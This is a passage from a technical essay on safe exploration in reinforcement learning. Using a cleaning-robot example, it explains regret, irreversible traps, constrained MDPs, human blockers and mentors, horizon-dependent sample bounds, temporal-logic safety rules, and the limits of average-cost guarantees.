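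Regret, the usual measure of the robot's loss, is the reward the best policy would have earned from the start minus the reward the robot earned. Suppose the robot opens the right door after t of its T steps. If the better room is there, the robot has lost half a point on each of the first t steps, so its regret is t/2. If the cellar is there, it loses half a point on each remaining step, so its regret is (T − t)/2. The two add up to T/2 for any t. Since the robot sees the same hall in both houses, it cannot choose a different t for each, and its expected regret is at least T/4 in one of them. That is at least 250 points over 1,000 steps and 2,500 over 10,000, so the average loss in that house is at least a quarter of a point per step, however long the task is.

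If the cellar has a ramp that takes 20 steps to climb, a robot that opens the door at once loses at most ten points, however long the task lasts, so its average loss per step falls towards zero as the task gets longer. Researchers call such regret sublinear. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one of the environments it considers possible at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if that one were real.

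Leike cites a regret bound from other researchers that depends on the agent's ability to recover. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it limits regret after t steps to dS√(At), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. A trap makes d infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

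Low regret may be too strict a standard, because it counts mistakes that the agent can no longer correct. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Let V^π be the expected discounted future reward of policy π after a given history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V\* be the highest value any policy could achieve after that history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V\* − V^π tends to zero with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. A robot stuck in the cellar still meets this standard, since no policy would do better there.

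Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this standard is dangerous too. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", a state in which the agent receives almost the maximum reward from then on. Under that assumption, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

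An event is accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and following a fixed plan for k steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least ε, where ε is above zero. For a fall down the stairs, the situation is standing at the top, the plan is to drive forward, k might be 2 and ε might be 0.9. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that either the agent is eventually destroyed or it loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities.

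The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot reaches the top of the stairs infinitely often but drives forward only three times, surviving each time.
2. Imagine a second house that is identical until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum forever. It is a strange house, but a computer program can describe it, so the robot has to become optimal there as well.
3. The robot never makes the fourth attempt, so its experience is the same in both houses. Whenever it stands at the top of the stairs in the second house, the best available value is 1, while its own value stays clearly below 1.
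4. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal. An agent that is must therefore drive forward infinitely often.
5. If each attempt destroys the robot with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of any length and to agents that become optimal only on average over time. The conclusion is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average, because opportunities for destruction may continue, provided they do not keep taking up a fixed share of the agent's time.

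The theorem describes an infinite future and doesn't say when the disaster will happen, so it does not predict what will happen to a robot that works for five years. An event can also become inaccessible without harm. If an owner screws a permanent gate across the stairs, a fall becomes inaccessible, but the robot is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense. Most importantly, the result applies only to agents that must become optimal in every computable environment. A designer can remove the case on which the proof depends by ruling out houses where a fourth fall earns endless points, but this requires knowledge from outside.

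### An agent that stops exploring

One reply is that a sensible agent would not insist on becoming optimal. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each environment it considers possible, updates these as it learns, and explores only when the expected gain is worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives a reward. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step has an expected value of at least 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action never gives a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again.

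If the action starts to yield reward at step 200, this agent will receive half the reward it could from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

The Bayesian agent's behavior also depends on its starting probabilities. At the two doors, it opens the right-hand one if it thinks the better room is more than 50% likely. If the cellar gives −30 points per step instead of 0, the threshold rises to 98.4%. The robot can't learn from the hall whether the true figure is 40% or 99%, so the designer's choice of starting probabilities decides whether it goes in. Leike shows that an unlucky or malicious choice can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically. Designers need outside knowledge to choose these probabilities well.

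### A guaranteed way back

A designer who cannot list the dangers in a house may still be able to require that the robot can always get home. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a novice who flies a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by switching it off. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, a return policy gets it home with probability at least δ. This probability is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible.

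Simpler definitions of safety fail for the robot. A list of safe places is not enough, because risks such as crossing the landing add up with every trip. Requiring that some way back exists is not enough either. If the way home is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong turn leads to the cellar, the robot has only a 50% chance of getting home even though a safe route certainly exists.

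Averaging over possible environments before planning is another mistake. Suppose a robot can either always cross a thick carpet or never cross it, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so the robot has a 99.9% chance of crossing within ten attempts. The true chance is 50%, however often the robot tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in practical time. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which subtracts a correction from each action's value according to how uncertain its outcome is. For the carpet, the correction is 0.5, which reduces the estimated chance of getting through from 50% to zero. The algorithm first finds the best policy for returning, then solves a constrained Markov decision process to find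 the best exploration policy that keeps the chance of return above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step, and it handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

The drawback is that the robot never enters a room it might not be able to leave, even if that room is the better one. It also needs a way to judge places before it visits them, such as a rule that similar-looking slopes behave alike. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) supplies such a rule for a simulated Mars rover, which had to avoid a hill it could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The full method covered more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version that checked whether each state was safe, but not whether the rover could get back from it, soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target.

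### A policy already known to be safe

Returning home does not prevent damage along the way. If the designer also knows one policy that stays within the cost budget, the agent can explore outwards from it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume a starting policy with a known expected cost c₀ that is strictly below the budget d. Their algorithm overestimates the cost of anything it has rarely tried and overestimates its reward as well, so the agent is curious about new behaviour but cautious about its price. It works as follows:

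1. Run the known policy until even the overestimate of its cost falls below (d + c₀)/2.
2. Find all the policies whose overestimated cost is within d.
3. Run the one with the highest estimated reward, record what happens, and return to step 1.

Suppose the budget is 25 bumps per run and the known route causes 5. The robot repeats that route until its overestimate of the route's bumps falls below 15. An untried route might cause a bump at each of 1,000 steps, but the robot can choose it in 1% of runs because 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 1,000 is just under 25. As the robot learns that the new route causes fewer bumps than it estimated, it can use that route more often.

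Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during learning has an expected cost within the budget. Over K episodes, total regret grows roughly in proportion to √K/(d − c₀), so learning is slow when the safe policy's expected cost, c₀, is close to the budget, d. But "zero violation" refers only to expected cost, so a single run on the untried route could still cause 1,000 bumps.

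The guarantee is weaker when the agent doesn't know a safe policy. If it knows only that one exists and how much of the safety budget that policy uses, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however many episodes follow. This total is net, so later cautious policies can offset earlier ones that exceeded the budget.

Both algorithms also rely on a reset between episodes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that periodic resets are a strong assumption. To reset the cleaning robot, someone would have to lift it out of the cellar and carry it back to its dock.

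A household robot can avoid bumps by staying in its dock, but a car at speed or an aircraft in flight has no such obvious fallback, and its designer may have only an imperfect controller to offer. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) starts from policies that may themselves break the constraints. Its algorithm alternates between increasing reward, staying close to the starting policy and moving back towards the permitted policies. On five control tasks it had a tenth of the violations of competing methods and 40% more reward on average, but it does not guarantee safety.

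### A person who blocks catastrophes

A person may recognise a dangerous action without being able to write a safe policy. In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a person had to watch every frame for 4.5 hours and block catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate that person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low enough to stop every known catastrophe, which also caused some false alarms.

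The agents in Pong and Space Invaders learned to play well without causing any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Some deaths remained because the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

The main difficulty is the human labour. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), which applies a similar scheme to simulated robots, estimates the total time as the time per judgement times the number of judgements. Its overseers needed only about 0.1 seconds per judgement, because the only danger was hitting an obstacle, and they finished in three to five hours. To collect examples faster, the researchers sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that it would not learn to stay away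 too soon.

Saunders and colleagues thought Montezuma's Revenge might require 100 million frames. At the same speed, judging that many would take nearly 2,800 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work. If each judgement took a second, it would take more than 13 years. They conclude that their scheme would need years of human time for other Atari games, and note that the task has to run slowly enough for a person to step in.

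### A mentor who answers questions

An agent that hands over control only when it needs help could save most of this labour. Cohen and colleagues designed a Bayesian agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It lets a mentor act in its place, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

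They tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps and got more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof covers only Mentee's exploration, so Mentee might still enter a trap while taking an action it wrongly estimates to be best.

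Plaut, Zhu and Russell study the chance of catastrophe directly. In their model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over the whole task. It learns only from the mentor's answers. They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Most situations it meets are then unlike any it has asked about, so it has to guess, and the small risks of wrong guesses accumulate.

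Their positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations. If x is the present situation and x′ an earlier one, following the advice given for x′ may change the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If L is 0.01 per centimetre, advice that the robot received 40 cm from the stairs adds at most two percentage points of risk when it uses that advice at 38 cm. The algorithm follows its learned policy if it has received the same advice in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks the mentor otherwise. The longer the task, the stricter its standard of similarity. As the number of steps grows, the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor tends to zero for the whole task, and so does the share of steps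 at which the agent asks.

The 2025 work extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the total reward of agent and mentor when both start from the same place. An agent that enters the cellar while its mentor takes the better room therefore has a regret that grows with every step, whereas the standard of asymptotic optimality would forgive it. They prove that regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about

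T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the formula gives these shares of steps at which the agent may have to ask:

| Dimensions | Task of 1 million steps | Task of 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask less often. But a camera image has thousands of dimensions, and unless the robot can reduce them to a few important ones, it could ask at nearly every step and still meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do. The researchers suggest that recorded experience could greatly reduce the number of questions.

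A mentor solves the problem of the two doors only by knowing what is behind them. If the mentor has never dared to open the right door, a robot that copies the mentor has no regret, even if the better room is behind that door. The guarantee is only that the robot will be about as safe and as successful as its mentor.

### Where help is hardest to find

The strongest objection is that outside knowledge is scarcest for long and novel tasks. The overseers in the Atari games only had to recognise a catastrophe that was about to happen, but a person watching the robot set off for the far bedroom would have to foresee a flat battery 400 steps later. In a new kind of building, there may be no tested policy to start from, and the mentor may know no more than the robot.

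Cohen and colleagues consider blocking better than asking a mentor if the overseer can recognise danger as it arises, because blocking interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments some sequences of actions will be dangerous without looking dangerous, so an overseer could fail to block them. A mentor might never take those actions, simply because they are unfamiliar, and an agent that explores only through its mentor would then avoid them too. This protects the robot, but the agent also misses any useful discoveries that unfamiliar actions would have led to.

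Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better to avoid the application. Cohen and colleagues compare agents to children, whose parents spend years arranging surroundings in which a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time children are on their own, they should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try. For a robot, the equivalent might be a padded room or a simulator, followed by a house with a gate on the stairs.

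This answer is convincing for permanent harm, because the argument from the two doors does not depend on any particular algorithm. It is a weaker reason to demand a mentor for every unfamiliar task. An agent can get back out of most unfamiliar situations, and a designer who can establish this makes much of the exploration safe, even without knowing what the agent will find there.

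## Whether a longer horizon itself makes safe learning harder

In a long task, risk can accumulate over more steps, and harm may come long after the decision that caused it. However, researchers have proved that for problems with a small, finite number of states, an agent needs hardly more attempts to learn a long task than a short one. Those proofs don't include safety limits, which can change the result.

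### Why more steps need not mean more attempts

In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow in proportion to the horizon H. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They count the episodes needed to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. They scale each episode's return to lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.05 always means 5% of the maximum. Without this scaling, a longer task would look harder simply because its total reward can be larger.

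The proof makes three assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, S, and actions, A.
- Rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 in any episode. The whole reward may arrive in a single step, so the result covers tasks in which success is rare.
- An action taken in a given state has the same chances of each outcome at every step of the episode.

Leaving out a constant factor, the number of episodes is then at most

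(S³A³ log²H / ε³) × log(SA/ε) × (S²A log(HS/ε) + log(1/δ)).

H appears only inside logarithms. If the horizon grows a thousandfold, from 10 steps to 10,000, the bound grows at most 64-fold.

The algorithm achieves this by using each step of experience to judge many policies:

1. It draws up a finite list of policies that includes a near-optimal one for every possible environment. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes depends on the logarithm of its length.
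2. It runs one of these policies and files the outcome of every step under the state and action that produced it.
3. To judge another policy, it simulates a run from the files. Each time the simulated agent takes an action, the algorithm uses the oldest outcome in the matching file that it has not yet used in that run.
4. If the files run out too often, it tries the new policy in the real environment and files those outcomes too.

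When the cleaning robot drives forward on the hall carpet at step 5, the result is also evidence about what the same action would do at step 500. A run of 10,000 steps yields a thousand times as many observations as a run of 10, which largely makes up for the extra steps the robot has to predict.

Later work removed the remaining logarithm. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives a bound that does not depend on H but grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) replaces the exponential with a polynomial. The newest improvement is in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table omits constants and all logarithms except those of H.

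| Result | Episodes needed | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | log³H |
| Li and colleagues | (SA) to a power proportional to S, divided by ε⁵ | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | S⁹A³/ε² | none |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none |

The first term in the last row, SA/ε², matches the lower limit for tasks that last a single step. A long task therefore takes about as many episodes as a one-step task when the required accuracy is high enough for this term to dominate. Even with only ten states and four actions, the first term is larger than the second only when ε is below about six billionths. At ε = 0.1, the first term is 4,000 and the second is 64 billion. These are upper limits, so an agent may need far fewer episodes, but the proofs do not guarantee it.

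### What counting episodes leaves out

Even if a longer task takes no more episodes to learn, the agent takes more steps, and each step can cause harm. Suppose the robot needs 1,000 episodes whether they last 100 steps or 10,000, so the two tasks are equally hard by the measure in these theorems. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of a violation, the robot can expect 100 violations while learning the short task and 10,000 while learning the long one.

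The theorems also hold the number of states fixed as H grows, but in many real tasks the number of states grows too. The robot's state includes its battery level and the list of rooms already clean. If it has to clean ten rooms instead of five, the list has 1,024 possible versions instead of 32, and a larger battery adds more levels. The extra difficulty in this case comes from the larger number of states, although an observer would see only that longer tasks take longer to learn.

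The effect of a longer horizon also depends on whether outcome probabilities stay the same throughout a run. Suppose someone opens the stair gate at step 300 of every run. The robot then can't use what it learned at the gate at step 5 to predict what will happen there at step 305. If the probabilities can change at every step, the robot has H times as many to learn. Zhang and colleagues explain that regret, the reward lost while learning, must then grow with √H. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to H.

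### The price of a strict limit

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much a limit on expected cost adds to the number of samples needed for learning. They set two goals for the final policy, both requiring an expected return within ε of the best that any policy can earn within the cost budget d. The relaxed goal allows the policy's expected cost to exceed d by up to ε, while the strict goal doesn't allow it to exceed d at all.

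Their agent can use a simulator to sample an outcome of any action in any state. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) proved similar results for an agent that has to gather its experience by running episodes. Both algorithms build a model from the samples and use a Lagrange multiplier to find a policy in it. The reward and cost at each step are between 0 and 1, so in Liu and colleagues' setting each can total as much as H over an episode. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

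| Goal | Samples from a simulator, discounted task | Episodes, task of H steps |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SAH³/ε² |
| Relaxed limit | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict limit | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The Slater constant, ζ, is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. It measures how much room the constraint leaves.

A relaxed limit therefore increases the number of episodes by at most constant and logarithmic factors, while a strict limit multiplies it by H²/ζ². With H = 100, a strict limit requires 10,000 times as many episodes if ζ = 1, but only 4 times as many if ζ = 50. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better than the bound for strict limits in the hardest environments, and Liu and colleagues show that this lower bound also applies to agents without a simulator.

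To see where the factor comes from, suppose the best policy uses the whole budget and earns 100 points in a 100-step run, while the safest policy causes ζ fewer bumps and earns nothing. The agent only has estimates of these costs. To be sure of staying within the budget, it has to aim for a total slightly below it, by some margin Δ. It can do this by following the safest policy on a share Δ/ζ of its runs, which loses up to 100 × Δ/ζ points on average. To lose no more than one point, it needs

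Δ ≤ ζ/100.

If ζ = 1, the margin can be at most 0.01 bumps, so the agent has to estimate the average number of bumps per episode to within about 0.01. If ζ = 50, an error of half a bump is acceptable. Under the relaxed goal with ε = 1, an error of about one bump is acceptable in either case. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so reaching the required precision takes about 10,000 times as many episodes as under the relaxed goal if ζ = 1, and about 4 times as many if ζ = 50.

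### Room relative to length

These bounds seem to contradict the earlier theorems, since H³ and H⁵ grow much faster than a logarithm. Most of the difference is a matter of units. Let e = ε/H and z = ζ/H, so that both quantities become fractions of the largest possible total. The bounds then become

SAH/e² for the relaxed goal and SAH/(e²z²) for the strict one.

The data needed for either goal now grows only in proportion to H. Zhang and colleagues describe this remaining factor of H as unavoidable when the environment can change at every step, and Liu and colleagues allow such changes. The strict goal needs 1/z² times as much data as the relaxed one at any task length. In the example, ζ = 1 leaves 1% of the largest possible total as room, and ζ = 50 leaves 50%.

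Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, reach a similar conclusion for tasks that never end. They measure reward, cost and ζ as averages per step and assume the agent has a simulator. Under a further condition on how much the estimated values vary, learning takes about SA(B + M)/ε² samples with a relaxed limit and 1/ζ² times as many with a strict one. B bounds the expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep returning to, and M bounds how much its starting state can affect its total reward or cost in the long run. Neither measures the length of the task, so a robot that recovers from any decision within 20 steps can have small values of both even if it works for years.

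A longer run therefore makes a strict limit harder to learn when it reduces the room as a share of the total. Whether it does depends on how the owner sets the budget. Suppose even the safest policy causes one bump every 20 steps. The owner could allow ten bumps per run, regardless of length, or one bump for every ten steps.

| Steps in the run | Bumps under the safest policy | Extra factor, budget of ten per run | Extra factor, budget of one per ten steps |
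|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 400 | 400 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 190 | 9.5 | 144,400 | 400 |
| 200 | 10 | no room left | 400 |

A budget that grows with the length of the run is reasonable for scratches on the furniture. But if a fall would destroy the robot, its owner will probably want the same small chance of a fall per run, however long the task is. The gap ζ between the budget and the safest policy's expected cost then shrinks relative to the length of the task, even if that policy never falls. With a cost of 1 per fall and a budget of 0.01 falls in a 100-step run, ζ can't be more than 0.01, so the strict goal takes at least 100 million times as many episodes as the relaxed one at the same ε.

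The relaxed goal also requires many episodes when the safety budget is small. With a budget of 0.01 falls per run and an ε of 1, a policy can average 1.01 falls per run and still meet the relaxed limit. For ε to be small compared with the budget, it would have to be about 0.001, which multiplies the number of episodes by a million. Vaswani and colleagues note that the permitted violation and the permitted loss of reward do not have to be equal, but their bound uses the same ε for both. The finding that a relaxed limit requires no extra episodes is therefore most useful for minor harms, where exceeding the budget slightly does not matter.

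All of these bounds concern expected cost, which can be low even if a run is disastrous. The strict goal also applies only to the policy the algorithm produces at the end. Liu and colleagues limit the total violation during learning, but they let episodes below the budget offset episodes above it. The bounds also describe the hardest possible environments, and a particular house may be much easier.

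### Rules with no end date

A rule that a household robot must never enter the stairwell has no time limit, so it still applies after H steps. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the water-tank shield also uses, can express the rule as "always not in the stairwell", and a learning algorithm can look for the policy most likely to obey it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy for this objective after a limited amount of experience.

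The standard guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm produces a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. For any given rule, the number of samples it needs must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may depend on nothing else. The theorem states that such an algorithm exists if and only if the rule is certain to be either satisfied or broken within some fixed number of steps. "Stay off the landing for the next 100 steps" meets this condition. "Never enter the stairwell" does not, because a robot that has stayed out for a million steps could still enter on the next one. "Eventually return to the dock" also fails, since a robot that has not yet returned might still do so.

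An example with two imaginary houses shows why. In both, the robot works on a landing and can keep to the left wall or the right wall. In the first house, each step along the left wall has a small probability p of taking the robot through a door into a closed room, where it stays safely forever. Each step along the right wall has the same probability of taking it into the stairwell. Otherwise, the robot stays on the landing. In the second house, the door and the stairwell switch sides.

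One wall is perfectly safe, while a robot that always keeps to the other will eventually fall with certainty. Until the robot has left the landing at least once, it has no evidence about which house it is in and can only guess. The probability that it has left within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

steps. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 steps if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because p could be smaller still, no fixed number of steps is enough for every house.

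Yang and colleagues allow the agent to return to the start at any time, and the theorem holds even for an agent with a simulator. The difficulty is therefore separate from the problem of traps, although in a real house the robot might get its first useful evidence from a fall. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the rule that the agent must eventually reach the safe state. As they reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed far more samples to find a good policy 90% of the time.

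A finite horizon solves the problem because very small risks no longer matter. If p is one in a million and the rule covers only 1,000 steps, a robot at the wrong wall has only a 0.1% chance of falling. To keep the chance of a fall to about 1% over H steps, the robot only has to detect values of p above about 0.01/H. By the formula, this takes at least about 160H steps, or 160 episodes of H steps, so the number of episodes is again independent of the horizon. But if the rule has to hold for a working life of five years, 160 episodes add up to 800 years of experience. A manufacturer could gather that much in a year with 800 robots, though some of them would probably fall.

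### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Yang and colleagues describe two results from 2014 that give guarantees for rules without an end date by assuming more about the environment. Brázdil and colleagues assume that the designer knows the smallest probability of any transition that can occur. If the designer knows that p is either zero or at least 1%, 1,000 uneventful steps along a wall are strong evidence that p is zero, because a wall that led to the stairwell would stay uneventful for that long at most about four times in 100,000. Fu and Topcu assume that the designer knows how long the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern, so its long-run behaviour becomes visible within a known time.

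Both assumptions rely on outside knowledge. They are plausible for a board game or a machine with a data sheet, but it's hard to see how anyone could establish that nothing in a house happens less often than once in a hundred steps. A worn stair sensor, for example, might fail once in a million steps.

A designer can also accept a weaker guarantee. Ashok and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm that runs for a fixed time and returns a policy and the ε it has established. In the worst case ε is 1, which guarantees nothing, but the owner knows this before relying on the policy.

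The classical shield avoids the problem because its designer supplies the model. In the example of the two houses, the designer would only need to know which wall has the stairwell behind it, not the value of p. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against learning a permanent safety rule purely by trial and error, but it is not an argument against enforcing such a rule.

### Harms beyond the reach of discounting

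Many practical agents deal with an infinite future by discounting it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a harm 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. An action that gains one point now and causes certain damage 500 steps later therefore looks worthwhile to the agent unless the penalty is more than about 152 points.

A cost budget has the same weakness if the costs are discounted, as they are in Vaswani and colleagues' version of the problem. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the owner sets a budget of 0.01, intending to allow at most one fall in a hundred runs. A policy that is certain to fall at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0066, so it stays within the budget.

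Raising γ to 0.999 restores much of a late harm's weight, but with ε and ζ unchanged, it also multiplies the relaxed sample bound by 1,000 and the strict one by 100,000. Much of this increase is again due to units, because the largest possible discounted total also grows tenfold. If ε and ζ grow in proportion, both bounds grow tenfold. A designer who wants the agent to take account of harms ten times further away should therefore expect to need about ten times as many samples, and many more if the room for cost does not also grow.

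No fixed discount factor suits a rule that has no end date. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) show that there is no robust way to turn a rule such as "always stay in safe states" into a discounted reward when the transition probabilities are unknown. A conversion is robust if any policy that is nearly the best at earning the reward is also nearly the best at obeying the rule. On the landing, let p be one in a million, γ be 0.99 and the penalty for falling be 1. The expected discounted penalty for keeping to the wrong wall is only about 0.0001, so the wrong wall scores almost as well as the right one. Yet a robot that keeps to the wrong wall indefinitely is certain to fall eventually. Alur and colleagues also proved independently that safety rules of this kind cannot be learned with the standard guarantee.

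Averaging cost over an endless task treats early and late steps equally, which suits a limit on wear or power consumption. It doesn't work for a single fall, because a one-time cost of 1 averages to zero over infinitely many steps unless the damage keeps adding cost afterwards. An undiscounted total over a stated period is a better measure for one-off harms, but the agent then has to estimate that total accurately.

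### Errors that build up in learned estimates

The theorems about finite problems assume a separate record for each state, which is impractical for camera images. A robot with a camera relies on a neural network instead, and the network's estimates contain errors that more data may not remove.

Length matters because the network's training target for one state usually includes its own estimate for the next. Any error in the later estimate passes into the earlier one, where the network may add another. Suppose a safety critic underestimates by a further 0.01 bumps at each step. Over 400 steps, the errors can add up to four bumps. If the errors were random and independent, most would cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.2 bumps. But an agent that looks for actions with few predicted bumps tends to choose the ones whose bumps it has underestimated, so the errors that affect its behaviour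 are more likely to be underestimates.

Discounting limits how much the critic's errors can build up. An error of 0.01 at each update can grow to at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99 and 10 when γ = 0.999. The designer therefore has to choose between a lower γ, which gives almost no weight to a late harm, and a higher γ, which may leave the critic's estimate of that harm far off.

Another remedy is to make each update cover more steps. If the target is the number of bumps observed over the next 25 steps plus the estimate for the state after that, only 16 updates separate the start of a 400-step task from its end. The same error of 0.01 per update then adds up to at most 0.16 bumps. But each target is also affected by chance events over 25 steps, and if the agent is learning from old data, those steps may reflect the choices of a worse policy.

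In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long horizon limits learning even when data is plentiful. They trained agents offline (from a fixed record of past behaviour) on difficult simulated tasks, with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual. Many existing algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance. Methods that shortened the horizon, either in the updates or by dividing the policy into levels, improved much more as the data grew.

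This is good evidence that a long horizon can itself be an obstacle for agents that use neural networks. It does not contradict the work of Wang and colleagues, whose agent has few enough states to keep a separate record for every state and action. But the experiments do not show that a shorter horizon would make exploration safer, because they measured task success rather than compliance with a cost budget, and agents that learn from a fixed dataset do not explore.

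Safety limits probably make estimation errors more serious. In the 100-step example with ζ = 1, the agent's estimate of its expected cost had to be accurate to within 0.01 bumps. A critic that is 0.01 too low at every update could be wrong by a whole bump, 100 times the allowed error, and running more episodes would not correct this if the network cannot represent the true costs. With 25-step updates, the error could still be 0.04, four times the allowed error. Longer updates also do not reduce the number of steps at which the robot could fall.

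## Whether keeping a limit on average is enough

Most guarantees for constrained learning limit only a policy's average cost. Suppose the cleaning robot is allowed an average of 25 bumps per run. A steady policy causes 25 bumps in every run. An erratic policy causes none in 95% of runs and 500 in the other 5%, perhaps because the robot sometimes gets stuck against a chair and keeps pushing for half of its 1,000 steps. The erratic policy's average is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so both policies comply.

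A learning algorithm may even select the erratic policy. It maximizes reward among the policies that comply, so it would select the erratic one for a single extra clean tile per run. Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier doesn't change this, because it multiplies the average cost, which is the same for both policies.

A limit on the average partly limits how often disasters happen. If runs average at most 25 bumps, at most 25/x of them can have x bumps or more, because no run can have a negative number of bumps. At most 5% of runs can therefore have 500 bumps or more, and the erratic policy reaches that maximum. An owner could lower the maximum to one run in a thousand by cutting the budget to an average of half a bump per run, but that would also rule out the steady policy, which may be harmless.

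### When a good run makes up for a bad one

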